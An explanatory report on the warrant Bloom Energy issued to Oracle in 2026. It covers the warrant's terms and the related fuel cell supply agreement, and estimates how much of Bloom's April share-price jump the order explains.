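# Bloom Energy's 2026 share warrant to Oracle and the rise in Bloom's stock

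## The two companies, the power agreement and the order of events

On April 9, 2026, Bloom Energy, a California fuel cell maker, issued its customer Oracle a warrant, which gave Oracle the right to buy 3,531,073 Bloom shares at $113.28 each until a set date. Four days later, the companies announced that Oracle planned to buy up to 2.8 gigawatts of Bloom's fuel cells, and Bloom's stock rose steeply. Oracle exercised the warrant on May 1.

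Oracle buys power equipment from Bloom under a power agreement, and Bloom gives Oracle the right to buy its stock under a separate warrant. Bloom published the full warrant but only a few sentences about the power agreement.

### What Bloom sells

Bloom designs, builds and installs solid oxide fuel cells, which stand next to a customer's building and turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. In each cell, a ceramic electrolyte separates air from fuel. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes electrically charged. The hot ceramic lets the charged oxygen through but blocks loose electrons. On the fuel side, the oxygen combines with hydrogen and carbon monoxide from the natural gas and gives up its extra electrons. These can return to the air side only through an outside wire, and their flow through it is the current the customer buys.

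The ceramic is zirconia stabilized with some scandium, a rare metal, according to the *Bloom Energy Corporation complaint* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit prompted by a press report that Bloom depends on Chinese scandium.

The cells don't burn the gas, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide than a gas turbine. They still release the carbon in the gas as carbon dioxide, which qualifies any claim by either company that the power is clean. The cells' performance is also disputed. Patel argued from government data in *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* that they fall short on efficiency, output and lifespan, though an investment fund tied to Patel's publisher, Hunterbrook, was betting against Bloom's stock at the time.

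### Why Oracle wants power on site

Oracle became known for database software and is now also a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers. Oracle (2026) reported on June 10 that it took in $67.4 billion in its fiscal year 2026, including $18.1 billion from renting out computing infrastructure, 77% more than the year before. Customers had signed contracts for $638 billion that Oracle had yet to earn, and large AI contracts made up most of the increase in that total over the last two quarters. Oracle was spending so heavily to build the capacity that its cash flow after capital investment was negative $23.7 billion for the year, and it needs electricity for the new data centers before it can rent them out.

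That electricity usually comes from the public grid, and a large new site can wait years for the utility to add lines, substations and generating plants. KR Sridhar, Bloom's chief executive, made this delay the center of the company's pitch on an earnings call on October 22, 2026. According to *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元*, Dong Jing's (董静) report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Sridhar said that engineers had designed the grid to supply many scattered customers and that concentrated demand from data centers now overwhelms it. He also repeated an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in missed revenue.

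Both men sell to people who build data centers quickly, so the figure deserves some suspicion. But even a fraction of it would explain why a buyer might care more about delivery time than the price of the power equipment.

Sridhar went further and said that Bloom's systems get approval fastest because they need no air-pollution permit. That is hard to reconcile with Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to power with Bloom's fuel cells. The campus's air quality permit was still undecided at the end of October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

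### The first order: 55 days

The commercial relationship became public on July 24, 2025, when Bloom Energy (2025) announced that it would install fuel cells at selected Oracle data centers in the United States. Bloom promised to power an entire data center within 90 days, but did not name the sites or disclose a price or quantity. In the same release, it said it had installed 1.5 gigawatts of capacity at more than 1,200 sites worldwide, including more than 0.4 gigawatts for data centers.

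Bloom later said it had delivered a fully working system to Oracle in 55 days, 35 days sooner than planned. On the October 2026 call, Sridhar said the site was in Utah and had received power in under two months.

This account covers one installation and comes from Bloom, which sold it. Bloom has not said how large the system was or what day it counted from, and a small system on a prepared site is much easier to install than one for a campus that needs a gigawatt. Oracle's next order is better evidence that the first one went well, but by the time the companies announced that order, Oracle also held a warrant that gained value whenever Bloom's stock rose.

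### The agreement of April 13, 2026

The larger deal is a master services agreement. Such a contract normally sets the general terms between two companies, and the customer then places separate orders under it. Bloom Energy (2026) said Oracle "intends to procure" up to 2.8 gigawatts of fuel cells under the agreement. It said the companies had already contracted 1.2 gigawatts of that total, with installation under way and due to continue into 2027.

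Oracle had ordered 1.2 gigawatts under contract. The 2.8 gigawatts was the most it intended to buy, and the words "up to" meant it had not committed to ordering any of the remaining 1.6 gigawatts, which made up 57% of the headline figure.

The headlines of two news reports made the deal sound a little firmer than Bloom had described it. Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026) opened by reporting that Oracle had "agreed to purchase" as much as 2.8 gigawatts. Sahay's Reuters report, *Bloom Energy to supply up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells*, cited Bloom as saying that it "would supply" up to that amount. Both reports later gave the contracted figure.

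Even the smaller number, the contracted capacity, was large for Bloom. It equaled four fifths of everything Bloom had installed anywhere by July 2025, and three times what the company had installed for data centers. Bloomberg estimates that one gigawatt meets the needs of about 750,000 American households at any one time, so the contracted capacity would serve about 900,000.

Bloom's announcement leaves a good deal out:

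- **Price.** Bloom gave no figure per kilowatt and no total, so an outsider cannot turn gigawatts into revenue without borrowing a price from somewhere else.
- **Penalties.** There is nothing on what Oracle would owe if it cancelled, or what Bloom would owe if it delivered late or the cells underperformed.
- **Timing of the rest.** The dates cover the 1.2 gigawatts only. Bloom set out no schedule for the other 1.6 and no date by which Oracle had to decide.
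- **Place.** The companies referred only to Oracle projects in the United States.

Investors could not fill these gaps from the Form 8-K that Bloom filed the same day, April 13. American companies use this form to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Bloom Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the full warrant as an exhibit, but not the master services agreement.

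### What a warrant is

A warrant works much like a stock option, except that the company itself issues it and normally creates new shares when the holder exercises it. Existing shareholders then own a slightly smaller part of the company, which is called dilution.

Suppose a company gives a customer a six-month warrant to buy 100 shares at an exercise price of $10, on a day when the shares trade at $10. The customer would gain nothing by exercising it immediately, so its intrinsic value (the share price minus the exercise price, multiplied by the number of shares) is zero.

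The warrant still has value. Suppose the shares are equally likely to trade at $14 or $6 when it expires. At $14, the customer buys them at $10 each and gains $400. At $6, the customer lets the warrant lapse and loses nothing. The average gain is $200. Since the intrinsic value is zero, the whole $200 is time value, which is what the warrant is worth because the price may still rise.

Now suppose the shares rise to $13 with some months left, so the intrinsic value is $300. If the price will end at either $17 or $9, again with even odds, the warrant will pay either $700 or nothing, an average of $350. The extra $50 is time value, which exists because the holder can choose not to exercise if the shares finish at $9. No time value remains on the last day. A holder who exercises early normally gives up whatever time value is left, so an early exercise needs an explanation.

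Bloom agreed to Oracle's warrant on October 28, 2025, and set the exercise price at that day's closing price of $113.28, according to Bloom Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). Like the warrant in the example, it therefore started with an intrinsic value of zero. Each dollar that Bloom's share price rose above $113.28 added about $3.5 million to that value.

### The order of events

Bloom issued the warrant more than five months after promising it, because the two companies still had to agree on its text. Bloom's shares then rose 12.6% to $198.65 in after-hours trading on April 13, as Sahay reported. By June 1 the price had doubled in two months, according to Bloomberg's *Bloom CEO Has No Plans to Sell Shares After AI Investor Run-up* (2026).

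On April 27, Oracle and the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets announced that Bloom's fuel cells would power Project Jupiter (Oracle, 2026). The same day, Bloom filed a prospectus supplement, a document companies use when shares will be sold to the public. Bloom Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of that date, which gives notice of the filing, does not name the seller.

Oracle exercised the warrant on May 1. Willis reported in *Oracle got Bloom warrant valued at $251.6 million* that it was a cashless exercise, in which the holder pays no money and receives fewer shares. In June Oracle wrote of "selling" its Bloom warrants, although it had already exercised the warrant for shares.

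| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 24, 2025 | Bloom announces its first work for Oracle and promises to power a whole data center within 90 days; it later reports delivery in 55 | Bloom Energy, Bloom Energy |
| October 28, 2025 | Bloom agrees to issue Oracle a warrant for 3,531,073 shares at $113.28 | Bloom Energy |
| October 30, 2025 | Bloom discloses that agreement in a Form 8-K | Bloom Energy |
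| April 9, 2026 | Bloom issues the warrant, which Oracle may exercise at once | Bloom Energy |
| April 13, 2026 | The companies announce the agreement for up to 2.8 gigawatts, 1.2 of them contracted; Bloom files the warrant's text | Bloom Energy, Bloom Energy |
| April 27, 2026 | Oracle and BorderPlex choose Bloom's cells for Project Jupiter; Bloom files a prospectus supplement | Oracle, Bloom Energy |
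| May 1, 2026 | Oracle exercises the warrant without paying cash | Willis |
| June 10, 2026 | Oracle lists the sale of its Bloom warrants among the year's one-time events | Oracle |
| October 9, 2026 | Original expiry date of the warrant | Bloom Energy |

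## What the warrant's terms gave Oracle

Bloom disclosed the warrant's terms in two Form 8-K filings, in October 2025 and April 2026. When Bloom promised the warrant in October, it set the number of shares and the exercise price. Several terms that made the warrant easy to turn into money appeared only in the April filing.

### Why 3,531,073 shares

The number of shares looks arbitrary, but multiplying it by the exercise price gives almost exactly $400 million:

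3,531,073 × $113.28 = $399,999,949

One more share would have taken the total past $400 million, so the companies evidently set the number of shares by dividing that sum by $113.28 and rounding down.

A "$400 million warrant" means a warrant with a total exercise price of $400 million, which is what Oracle would have paid if it bought all the warrant's shares with cash. That sum was not the warrant's value, and Oracle had not put it into Bloom, though Bloom's October filing made this less clear by calling the arrangement "this investment". Neither filing mentions any payment for the warrant itself, and Oracle could watch the share price before deciding whether to pay anything.

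Because the companies fixed the total at $400 million, a lower exercise price let Oracle buy more shares and pay less for each. The total would have covered 4,000,000 shares at $100 each, but only 3,200,000 at $125. Oracle's benefit therefore depended heavily on which day's price the companies used.

The warrant threatened only modest dilution for Bloom's other shareholders. Bloom Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the third quarter lists 236,510,755 shares outstanding on October 22, 2025, so the warrant covered about 1.5% of the company. If Oracle had bought all the warrant's shares with cash, an investor who owned 10% of Bloom would have ended up with about 9.85%. On October 30, Bloom announced a debt exchange in which it expected to give holders of its older convertible notes about 42.4 million new shares, twelve times as many as the warrant covered.

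### A price from minutes before the results

The companies used the closing price on October 28, 2025. The New York Stock Exchange closes at 4 p.m., and Bloom was due to publish its third-quarter results at about 4:05 p.m. that day, according to South (2025) in *Live Earnings*, a running log of the announcement.

Bloom reported revenue of $519 million, about a fifth more than analysts had expected. The shares barely moved at first but were up 4.6% by 4:28 p.m. On the conference call that followed, Bloom said it expected to beat its earlier forecast for the year and would expand its factory capacity to two gigawatts by December 2026. By 7:27 p.m. the shares traded at $134.50, nearly 19% above the price at which Oracle would be able to buy them.

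The next day, Bloom's shares rose 21.82% to $138 during regular trading, according to Webull's *Bloom Energy's Power Play With Data Centers Sends Stock Skyrocketing*. Bloom Energy (2025) reported a closing price of $127.85 for October 30 when it priced $2.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. At that price, the promised warrant already had an intrinsic value of about $51 million.

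News of the warrant cannot explain the jump on October 29, because Bloom did not disclose it until October 30. Bloom signed its quarterly report on October 28, and the section on events after the end of the quarter does not mention the warrant. The lower close on October 30 is harder to interpret, since investors were also weighing the note issue and the new shares from the debt exchange.

If the companies had waited two days and used the October 30 close of $127.85, the same $400 million would have covered 3,128,666 shares, which is 402,407 fewer. If Bloom's shares later traded at $200, Oracle would have gained about $226 million by exercising on those terms, compared with about $306 million on the actual terms, a difference of some $80 million.

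It is unclear whether the choice of price was a favor to Oracle. A closing price on the day of an agreement is an ordinary choice, and nobody could be certain how investors would react. The shares had already risen 385% that year, so even strong results might have disappointed. But when the market closed, Bloom knew its results and what it planned to say on the call, and ordinary investors did not. Bloom has not disclosed what time it reached the agreement, why it chose that day or whether Oracle had seen the figures. Using an average of closing prices over the following week would have avoided the problem of setting the price before investors had this information.

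The investors who bought the new notes would pay a much higher price per share than Oracle. They could convert their notes into shares at about $194.97 each, 52.5% above the October 30 close. Their deal also differs from Oracle's in other ways. Their right to convert lasts until 2030, and Bloom must repay the notes if they never use it, but they paid cash up front.

### Five months between the price and the warrant

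In October, Bloom agreed to issue a warrant, "subject to the negotiation of a warrant mutually acceptable" to both companies. It issued the warrant 163 days after the companies set the price. Bloom's share price rose substantially in the meantime, but the warrant's exercise price and the number of shares it covered stayed the same.

The warrant's six-month life began only when Bloom issued it, so the warrant would expire 346 days after the price was set. If the six months had started in October, the warrant would have expired on April 28, 2026, three days before Oracle exercised it.

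During the wait, Oracle had only the promise of a warrant. It could not yet buy any shares, and it might have ended up with nothing if the companies had failed to agree on the warrant's text. But the promise became more attractive as Bloom's share price rose, and Oracle would have lost no money if the price had fallen. Willis reported that Bloom valued the warrant at $251.6 million when it was issued.

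The delay may have helped Bloom too. Bloom could have waited to sign the warrant until it was satisfied with Oracle's orders. Four days after it signed, the two companies announced a much larger power agreement, which they were presumably also working on during the delay. The dates fit that explanation, but neither filing describes such a bargain, and Bloom has not said why the negotiation took more than five months.

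The two filings differ most on how Oracle could use the warrant:

| Term | Promise, October 2025 | Warrant, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and exercise price | 3,531,073 at $113.28 | Unchanged |
| Expiry | Six months after issue | 5 p.m. Eastern time, October 9, 2026 |
| Vesting | Not mentioned | Complete at issue |
| Payment | Procedures still to be agreed | Cash or cashless, as Oracle chooses |
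| Anti-dilution adjustments | "Customary" | "Customary" |
| Transfer of the warrant | Restrictions still to be agreed | Only with Bloom's written consent |
| Registration of the shares | Not mentioned | Oracle has certain registration rights |
| Votes and dividends | None before exercise | Not mentioned in the summary |

### How Oracle could exercise it

A warrant vests when its holder gains the right to exercise it. Oracle's warrant was fully vested when Bloom issued it, so Oracle could have bought all the shares on April 9, four days before the public heard about the power agreement. Bloom could not delay the exercise or cancel part of it if the relationship went badly.

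Oracle could also exercise the warrant in parts. For example, it could have taken the gain on a million shares and kept the rest in case the price rose further.

It had two ways to pay. In a cash exercise, Oracle would have paid Bloom $400 million and received all 3,531,073 shares. For a cashless exercise, the usual formula is:

shares received = shares under the warrant × (share price − exercise price) ÷ share price

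At a share price of $200, this comes to 1,531,073 shares, worth about $306 million. Oracle in effect gives up the other 2,000,000 shares, worth $400 million, to cover the exercise price. A cash exercise would produce the same gain, because Oracle would pay $400 million for shares worth about $706 million.

The choice between a cash and a cashless exercise mattered more to Bloom than to Oracle. A cash exercise would have given Bloom $400 million to spend on factories, while a cashless one would have raised no money. But at $200 a share, a cash exercise would have required Bloom to issue more than twice as many new shares, diluting existing shareholders more. Oracle was spending far more on data centers than its business brought in, and with a cashless exercise it would not have to find $400 million.

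The choice of method belonged to Oracle, so Bloom could not insist on the cashless exercise it preferred. On May 1, Oracle received 1,905,433 shares through a cashless exercise, and Bloom gave it another 248,798 "inducement shares" for choosing that method, according to Willis.

The deadline was 5 p.m. on October 9, 2026, an hour after the stock market closed, so Oracle could have waited to see the last day's closing price before deciding whether to exercise the warrant. The warrant's short life mostly favored Bloom, which would know within six months how many shares it had to issue. The warrant would also expire before Bloom finished installing the 1.2 gigawatts Oracle had ordered, because that work was due to continue into 2027.

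### What protected Oracle while it waited

The anti-dilution adjustments protected Oracle against changes, such as stock splits, that would lower the value of each share without lowering the value of Bloom itself. If Bloom split every share into two, the price of each would roughly halve, and a right to buy at $113.28 would lose much of its value. The adjustment would double the number of shares Oracle could buy to 7,062,146 and halve the exercise price to $56.64 per share, keeping the total exercise price at $400 million.

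The clause's name is a little misleading, because ordinary adjustments of this kind do not protect the holder's percentage of the company when the company sells new shares at the market price. Some warrants also lower the exercise price if the company later sells shares cheaply. Bloom Energy called Oracle's adjustments "customary" in the April filing and did not list them in its summary.

Until it exercised the warrant, Oracle had no vote at Bloom's shareholder meetings and no right to dividends. Its stake would have been only about 1.5%, so it gave up little influence. The lack of dividend rights would have mattered only if Bloom had paid a large dividend before October 2026, because a company's share price normally falls when it pays one.

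### How Oracle could turn it into money

Oracle could not sell or assign the warrant without Bloom's written consent, which let Bloom keep it out of the hands of a bank or hedge fund with no interest in fuel cells. The restriction also meant that exercising early could make sense for Oracle if it wanted cash or feared a fall in the price. The owner of an ordinary traded option would do better to sell it, collecting its time value along with its intrinsic value. Without Bloom's consent, Oracle could get cash only by exercising the warrant and selling the shares, which meant giving up any remaining time value.

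In principle, Oracle could also have protected its gain by borrowing Bloom shares, selling them at the high price and later returning shares obtained through the warrant. Some warrants restrict this kind of hedging. The notice at the top of chipmaker AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), issued the same October, restricts both hedging and transfer. Bloom's summary mentions restrictions only on transfer and assignment.

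Once Oracle had the shares, registration rights made them easier to sell. Bloom issued the warrant privately, under an exemption from registering securities with the regulator. Someone who gets shares this way normally has to wait six months before selling them freely on the public market. After a cashless exercise, the time the holder has already owned the warrant usually counts toward the six months, but Oracle would still have had to wait until October 9.

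Registration removes the wait. The company files a document that describes the shares and names the holder who may sell them, and buyers then receive ordinary tradable stock. Bloom's prospectus supplement of April 27 came four days before Oracle exercised the warrant, which suggests Bloom was preparing for Oracle to sell.

The April filing also states that the shares would be "freely tradable, subject to applicable securities laws". Its summary mentions no lock-up, a common promise to keep shares for a minimum period, and no other requirement that Oracle hold the shares. Together with the registration rights, this allowed Oracle to treat the warrant as a source of cash.

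### No condition tied to purchases

Neither filing makes the warrant conditional on Oracle buying anything from Bloom. Oracle's warrant vested all at once, although a company can reward a customer's orders by having a warrant vest in stages as the customer buys more. Bloom disclosed no minimum order and no duty to return the shares if Oracle cancelled an order. Under these terms, Oracle could have exercised the warrant on April 9, sold the shares and never placed another order.

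The warrant's disclosed terms gave Bloom no extra means of enforcing Oracle's existing contracts for 1.2 gigawatts, and no right to make Oracle buy the remaining 1.6 gigawatts. The existing power contracts, which are unpublished, may themselves include heavy cancellation charges.

Both filings connect the warrant to the companies' partnership on power for AI data centers, but neither names a site or an order. Willis asked whether Bloom had negotiated the warrant in connection with Project Jupiter, the wider partnership or both. Katja Gagen, Bloom's head of corporate communications, did not answer the question, saying the company could not go beyond its announcements and public filings.

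## How far Bloom's stock rose in April 2026, and why

Bloom's stock closed at $176.67 on April 13, 2026, shortly before investors learned of the larger Oracle agreement. It closed at $219.04 the next day, up 24%. The stock had already risen 20% in the three trading days before the announcement, so the agreement can explain only part of that month's rise.

### Daily prices and the weekly gain

The April 13 close comes from Moadel's *Bloom Energy Rockets 23%* (2026), and the April 14 close from StockStory's *Why Is Bloom Energy (BE) Stock Soaring Today* (2026). Prices for the other days come from the data services Twelve Data, Equibles and AlphaQuery, in *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE)*, and from MarketBeat's notes on daily moves, including *Bloom Energy (NYSE:BE) Shares Up 4.9%*.

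| Date in 2026 | Price | Change since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | $132.45 | | MarketBeat |
| April 2 | $135.63 | +2.4% | Twelve Data |
| April 8 | $146.78 | +8.2% | MarketBeat |
| April 9 | $159.86, during trading | +8.9% | MarketBeat |
| April 10 | $166.35 | +4.1% | Equibles |
| April 13 | $176.67 | +6.2% | Moadel |
| April 14 | $219.04 | +24.0% | StockStory |
| April 17 | $207.86 | −5.1% | MarketBeat |
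| April 20 | $218.08, during trading | +4.9% | MarketBeat |
| April 21 | $220.91 | +1.3% | AlphaQuery |

The size of the gain "in a week" depends heavily on the choice of days:

| From the close on | To | Trading days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | April 14 | 7 | 61.5% |
| April 8 | April 14 | 4 | 49.2% |
| April 8 | April 17 | 7 | 41.6% |
| April 10 | April 14 | 2 | 31.7% |
| April 10 | April 17 | 5 | 25.0% |
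| April 13 | April 20, during trading | 5 | 23.4% |

Bloom's stock gained nearly 50% in a week only if the week is measured from April 8 to April 14. Over those four trading days, it rose $29.89 a share before the Oracle announcement and $42.37 after it. A 43% gain from the same starting price would put the stock at about $210, a level it passed during trading on April 14. In the calendar week of the announcement, from one Friday's close to the next, the stock gained 25%.

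Reports of the year-to-date gain differ for the same reason. On April 14, Moadel put it at 150% and StockStory at 122%. Moadel counted from the last close of 2025, $86.89. StockStory's figure fits a count from the first close of 2026, $98.69 according to Stoculator, another price service.

### Why reports of the jump disagree

Journalists measured the jump at different times. Sahay reported a 12.6% rise to $198.65 in after-hours trading on April 13. That price was 12.4% above the $176.67 close, so Sahay probably used a slightly different starting price. Benzinga, a financial news service, reported a 15% gain to nearly $203, also in after-hours trading. Few people trade after hours, so a small number of orders can move the price a lot.

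The next morning, Moadel (2026), in *Bloom Energy Jumps 14%, Oracle Rises 7%*, reported that the stock was up 14% in early trading. By midday it was up 23%, at about $217. The gain had slipped to 19.8% when StockStory reported on it in the afternoon, but the stock recovered to close at $219.04.

StockStory reported a 19.8% gain and a closing price of $219.04 in the same article, so readers could easily assume that the two figures match. The closing price was 24% above the previous day's, whereas a 19.8% gain corresponds to a price of about $211.65.

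Oracle's shares also rose on April 13, by 12.69% to $155.62. Andriyanto, in *Oracle Stock Jumps 12% on Massive Bloom Energy Power Deal*, attributed the gain to the agreement, but the timing makes this doubtful. If investors had known about the agreement while the market was open, Bloom's shares should have jumped then too, but they rose only 6% that day and their big move began after the close. It would also be surprising for an order for power equipment to raise the value of a company as large as Oracle by an eighth in a day. Something else probably lifted Oracle's shares, and if it was general optimism about AI data centers, it may have contributed to Bloom's 6% rise as well.

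### The abnormal return

A stock can rise on the day of an announcement just because most stocks are rising. Researchers therefore calculate an abnormal return, the part of a stock's move not explained by the movement of the market or of similar stocks. The simplest version subtracts the market's return from the stock's.

On April 14, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 81.14 points to 6,967.38, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/14/2026* (2026). That is a gain of 1.18%:

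abnormal return = 23.98% − 1.18% = 22.80 percentage points

This assumes that Bloom normally rises 1% when the market rises 1%, but Bloom's stock usually swings much more. Beta measures how far a stock tends to move for each 1% move in the market. Google Finance listed Bloom's beta as 3.18 at the end of April, so a 1.18% rise in the market would normally go with a rise of about 3.75% in Bloom:

abnormal return = 23.98% − (3.18 × 1.18%) = 20.23 percentage points

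Estimates of beta vary, and the 3.73 that Google Finance showed three months later would lower the result to 19.6 points. Under any of these assumptions, the market accounts for less than a fifth of the day's gain.

The gain was also large by Bloom's standards. StockStory counted 89 moves of more than 5% in the previous year, or more than one every three trading days, so a 5% move would not have been unusual. AlphaQuery put Bloom's annualized volatility over the 20 trading days to April 21 at 101%, equivalent to a typical daily move of about 6.4%. The abnormal return on April 14 was more than three times that. Those 20 days include April 14 itself, which raises the volatility figure, so the comparison understates how unusual the day was.

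Results for the week are less clear, because the market was also recovering. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/7/2026* (2026) and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/21/2026* (2026) supply the index levels for the longer periods:

| Period | Bloom | S&P 500 | Abnormal return, simple | Abnormal return, with beta of 3.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13 to 14 | 24.0% | 1.2% | 22.8 points | 20.2 points |
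| April 13 to 20 | 23.4% | 3.2% | 20.2 points | 13.1 points |
| April 13 to 21 | 25.0% | 2.6% | 22.5 points | 16.8 points |
| April 8 to 14 | 49.2% | about 2.9% | about 46 points | about 40 points |

Bloom's April 20 price was recorded during trading. The last row uses an estimate of the S&P 500's level during trading on April 8.

Over the five trading days after the announcement, the abnormal return was between 13 and 20 percentage points. The range is wide because, with a beta above 3, Bloom would be expected to gain about 10% from the market's rise that week alone. The abnormal return is largest when measured from April 8, but about two fifths of Bloom's rise in that period came before the announcement, so that figure is a poor measure of the announcement's effect.

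Comparing Bloom with other fuel cell stocks instead of the S&P 500 helps account for changes in gas prices and in demand for AI power, which affect them all. But the comparison can mislead, because those stocks can also rise on good news about Bloom. On April 29, after Bloom published strong quarterly results, its stock closed up 27.21%, according to News Quantified. FuelCell Energy, a smaller rival, rose 37.22% the same day, while the S&P 500 barely moved. Bloom's abnormal return was therefore about 27 points against the index and minus 10 points against FuelCell Energy. Bloom's results probably made investors hopeful about fuel cells in general, so the negative figure isn't evidence that the results hurt its stock.

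Clean energy funds have a similar flaw, because Bloom makes up a large share of them. It accounted for 9.40% of the iShares Global Clean Energy ETF, according to Webull, so a 24% rise in Bloom would by itself lift the fund by more than 2%.

Industrial companies are a broader group and depend less on Bloom. Webull reported that the industrial sector was up 0.63% on April 14 when Bloom was up 20.88%, a difference of about 20 points. Rival fuel cell makers would have had to gain 24% that day to account for Bloom's whole rise. If they gained 5%, Bloom's abnormal return was still 19 points.

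### The rise in market value and the size of the orders

The jump on April 14 added far more to Bloom's market value than the new orders were worth. Bloom had about 281 million shares, according to Google Finance, many more than in October because of the debt exchange. Each share gained $42.37:

$42.37 × 281 million = $11.9 billion

About $10 billion of that remains after allowing for the market's rise and Bloom's high beta.

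The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the Oracle agreement added about $3.8 billion to Bloom's backlog, the value of orders it has yet to fill, according to Particle.news' *Bloom Energy Expands Oracle Deal to Supply Up to 2.8 GW*. An older Jefferies estimate offers a check. Its analyst Dushyant Ailani had calculated that 50 megawatts of fuel cells would bring Bloom about $160 million, as reported in Oninvest's *Bloom Energy shares are up 580% for the year*. That is $3.2 million per megawatt, which gives:

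- **Contracted capacity:** 1,200 megawatts × $3.2 million = $3.84 billion
- **Everything Oracle planned to buy:** 2,800 megawatts × $3.2 million = $8.96 billion

The first result is close to the $3.8 billion, so Jefferies seems to have counted only the capacity under contract. This match does not confirm the price, because both figures come from the same bank and may share an assumption.

Even the full 2.8 gigawatts would bring in less revenue than the $11.9 billion rise in Bloom's market value. Bloom expected a gross margin of about 32% for 2026, so it would keep about 32 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of making and installing its products. At that margin, the contracted capacity would earn Bloom about $1.2 billion before research, administration and tax.

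These estimates probably leave out the revenue Bloom earns from servicing its fuel cells. Its service backlog was about $14 billion, more than twice its product backlog of about $6 billion. If Oracle's order brought service work in the same proportion, that work would add about $9 billion, spread over the life of the service contracts.

Investors must also have expected further orders, from Oracle or from other hyperscalers. Jefferies' revenue forecasts make a large rise in the stock less surprising. The bank thought Bloom's revenue could exceed the average forecast by 20% for 2026 and 51% for 2027 if Oracle's installations went to plan, according to the Miami Herald's *Analysts reset Bloom Energy rating as stock explodes higher* (2026). If investors pay the same price for each dollar of expected revenue, a 20% higher forecast leads to a 20% higher share price. But Moadel put the stock at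 119 times the company's expected earnings, so investors were already paying for many years of growth that Bloom had yet to deliver.

### Possible causes

Oracle's order is the strongest explanation for the jump on April 14. Investors already knew that Oracle was a customer, but not how much it would buy. Ailani had guessed that the first projects totaled 15 to 50 megawatts and treated further orders as rumor. Oracle contracted for 24 times the top of that range. Bloom's stock began to jump within hours of the announcement and was slightly higher a week later, as one would expect if investors had learned something lasting about the company.

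The warrant's effect on the stock is harder to assess. The warrant's text and the order became public between one market close and the next, and Bloom Energy mentioned the warrant when it announced the order, so their effects cannot be separated by dates alone. The abnormal return of 20 to 23 points measures their combined effect.

But investors had known the warrant's price and size since October 30, 2025, so their reaction then is a rough test of its effect on the stock. Between the closes of October 29 and October 31, Bloom's stock slipped about 1%, from $133.71 to $132.16, according to Stoculator. The note sale and debt exchange may have hidden a small positive effect, but the stock did not jump as it did in April. The promised warrant also didn't keep the stock from falling to $76.97 by December 17, a third below the exercise price.

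The April filing newly disclosed that Bloom had issued the warrant and that Oracle could exercise it immediately without buying anything more. This was, if anything, slightly bad for Bloom's other shareholders, since Oracle could now take a gain at their expense. That gain was less than half of 1% of Bloom's market value at the April 13 close, so its direct effect on the stock should have been tiny.

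Some investors may have seen the warrant as a sign of Oracle's confidence in Bloom, though it was weak evidence of that because Oracle paid nothing for it and could sell the shares at once. Moadel argued in his early report that the warrant gave Oracle a stake in Bloom's success and showed a closer relationship than a supplier and customer usually have.

The warrant could still have helped cause the rise indirectly, even if no investor cared about the filing, because Bloom may have had to offer it to win the order. Share prices cannot be used to test this, because they do not show what Oracle would have ordered without a warrant.

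The general market explains more of the rise before April 13. On April 8, a ceasefire in the Iran war set off a worldwide rally. Benzinga's *What's Going On With Bloom Energy Stock Wednesday?* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was up 2.36% that day and Bloom was at $148.45. Oil prices fell sharply, and investors became more hopeful about interest rate cuts, which help companies whose customers borrow to build expensive equipment.

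The next day, April 9, Bloom's stock rose again, by almost 9% at one point, with no new announcement from the company. Bloom issued the warrant that day, but the public did not learn of it until April 13. Benzinga's *Bloom Energy Stock Is Skyrocketing* (2026) attributed the rise to momentum trading, in which traders were buying stocks that had already been rising and that tend to swing more than the market. International Business Times' *Bloom Energy Stock Rockets 7.3% Past $157* also pointed to continued enthusiasm about AI power demand.

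The trading volume on April 9 doesn't suggest that news of the warrant or the order had leaked. MarketBeat counted 10.3 million shares traded that day, 9% below the daily average, although International Business Times described the volume as elevated. A leak known to only a few traders might not show up in the total, so the volume doesn't rule one out.

Short covering may have added to the rise. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. If the price rises, some buy shares back to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. *Bloom Energy jumps as short-covering and bullish AI-power outlook extend rebound* (2026), a market note of April 10, named short covering as one cause of that day's gain but gave no figures for it.

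Short sellers buying back shares may have made the jump faster or a little higher, but this is unlikely to have caused most of it. In October 2025, short sellers had sold 39.43 million borrowed Bloom shares, about 19% of those available for public trading, according to Twelve Data. If a similar number of shares were still sold short in April, the sudden 12% rise in after-hours trading would have pressured many short sellers to buy shares back. But that buying ends once they have closed their bets, and the price often falls back afterward. Bloom's stock lost 5% between April 14 and April 17 and had regained it all by April 21.

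Bloom's new chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, also started on April 13. The company had named him earlier, so his arrival was not news.

The order probably accounts for most of the abnormal return on April 14, but the ceasefire rally and momentum better explain the 20% rise over the previous three trading days.

### How analysts reacted

Optimistic analysts treated the order as proof that demand for AI computing had reached Bloom. The bank JPMorgan raised its price target, an estimate of what a share should be worth, from $166 to $231 and called the agreement an "additional stamp of approval", according to Moadel. Nicholas Amicucci of the research firm Evercore ISI told Bloomberg that it was a "clear signal" of AI demand turning into orders measured in gigawatts. Even so, JPMorgan's new target was only about 5% above the April 14 close.

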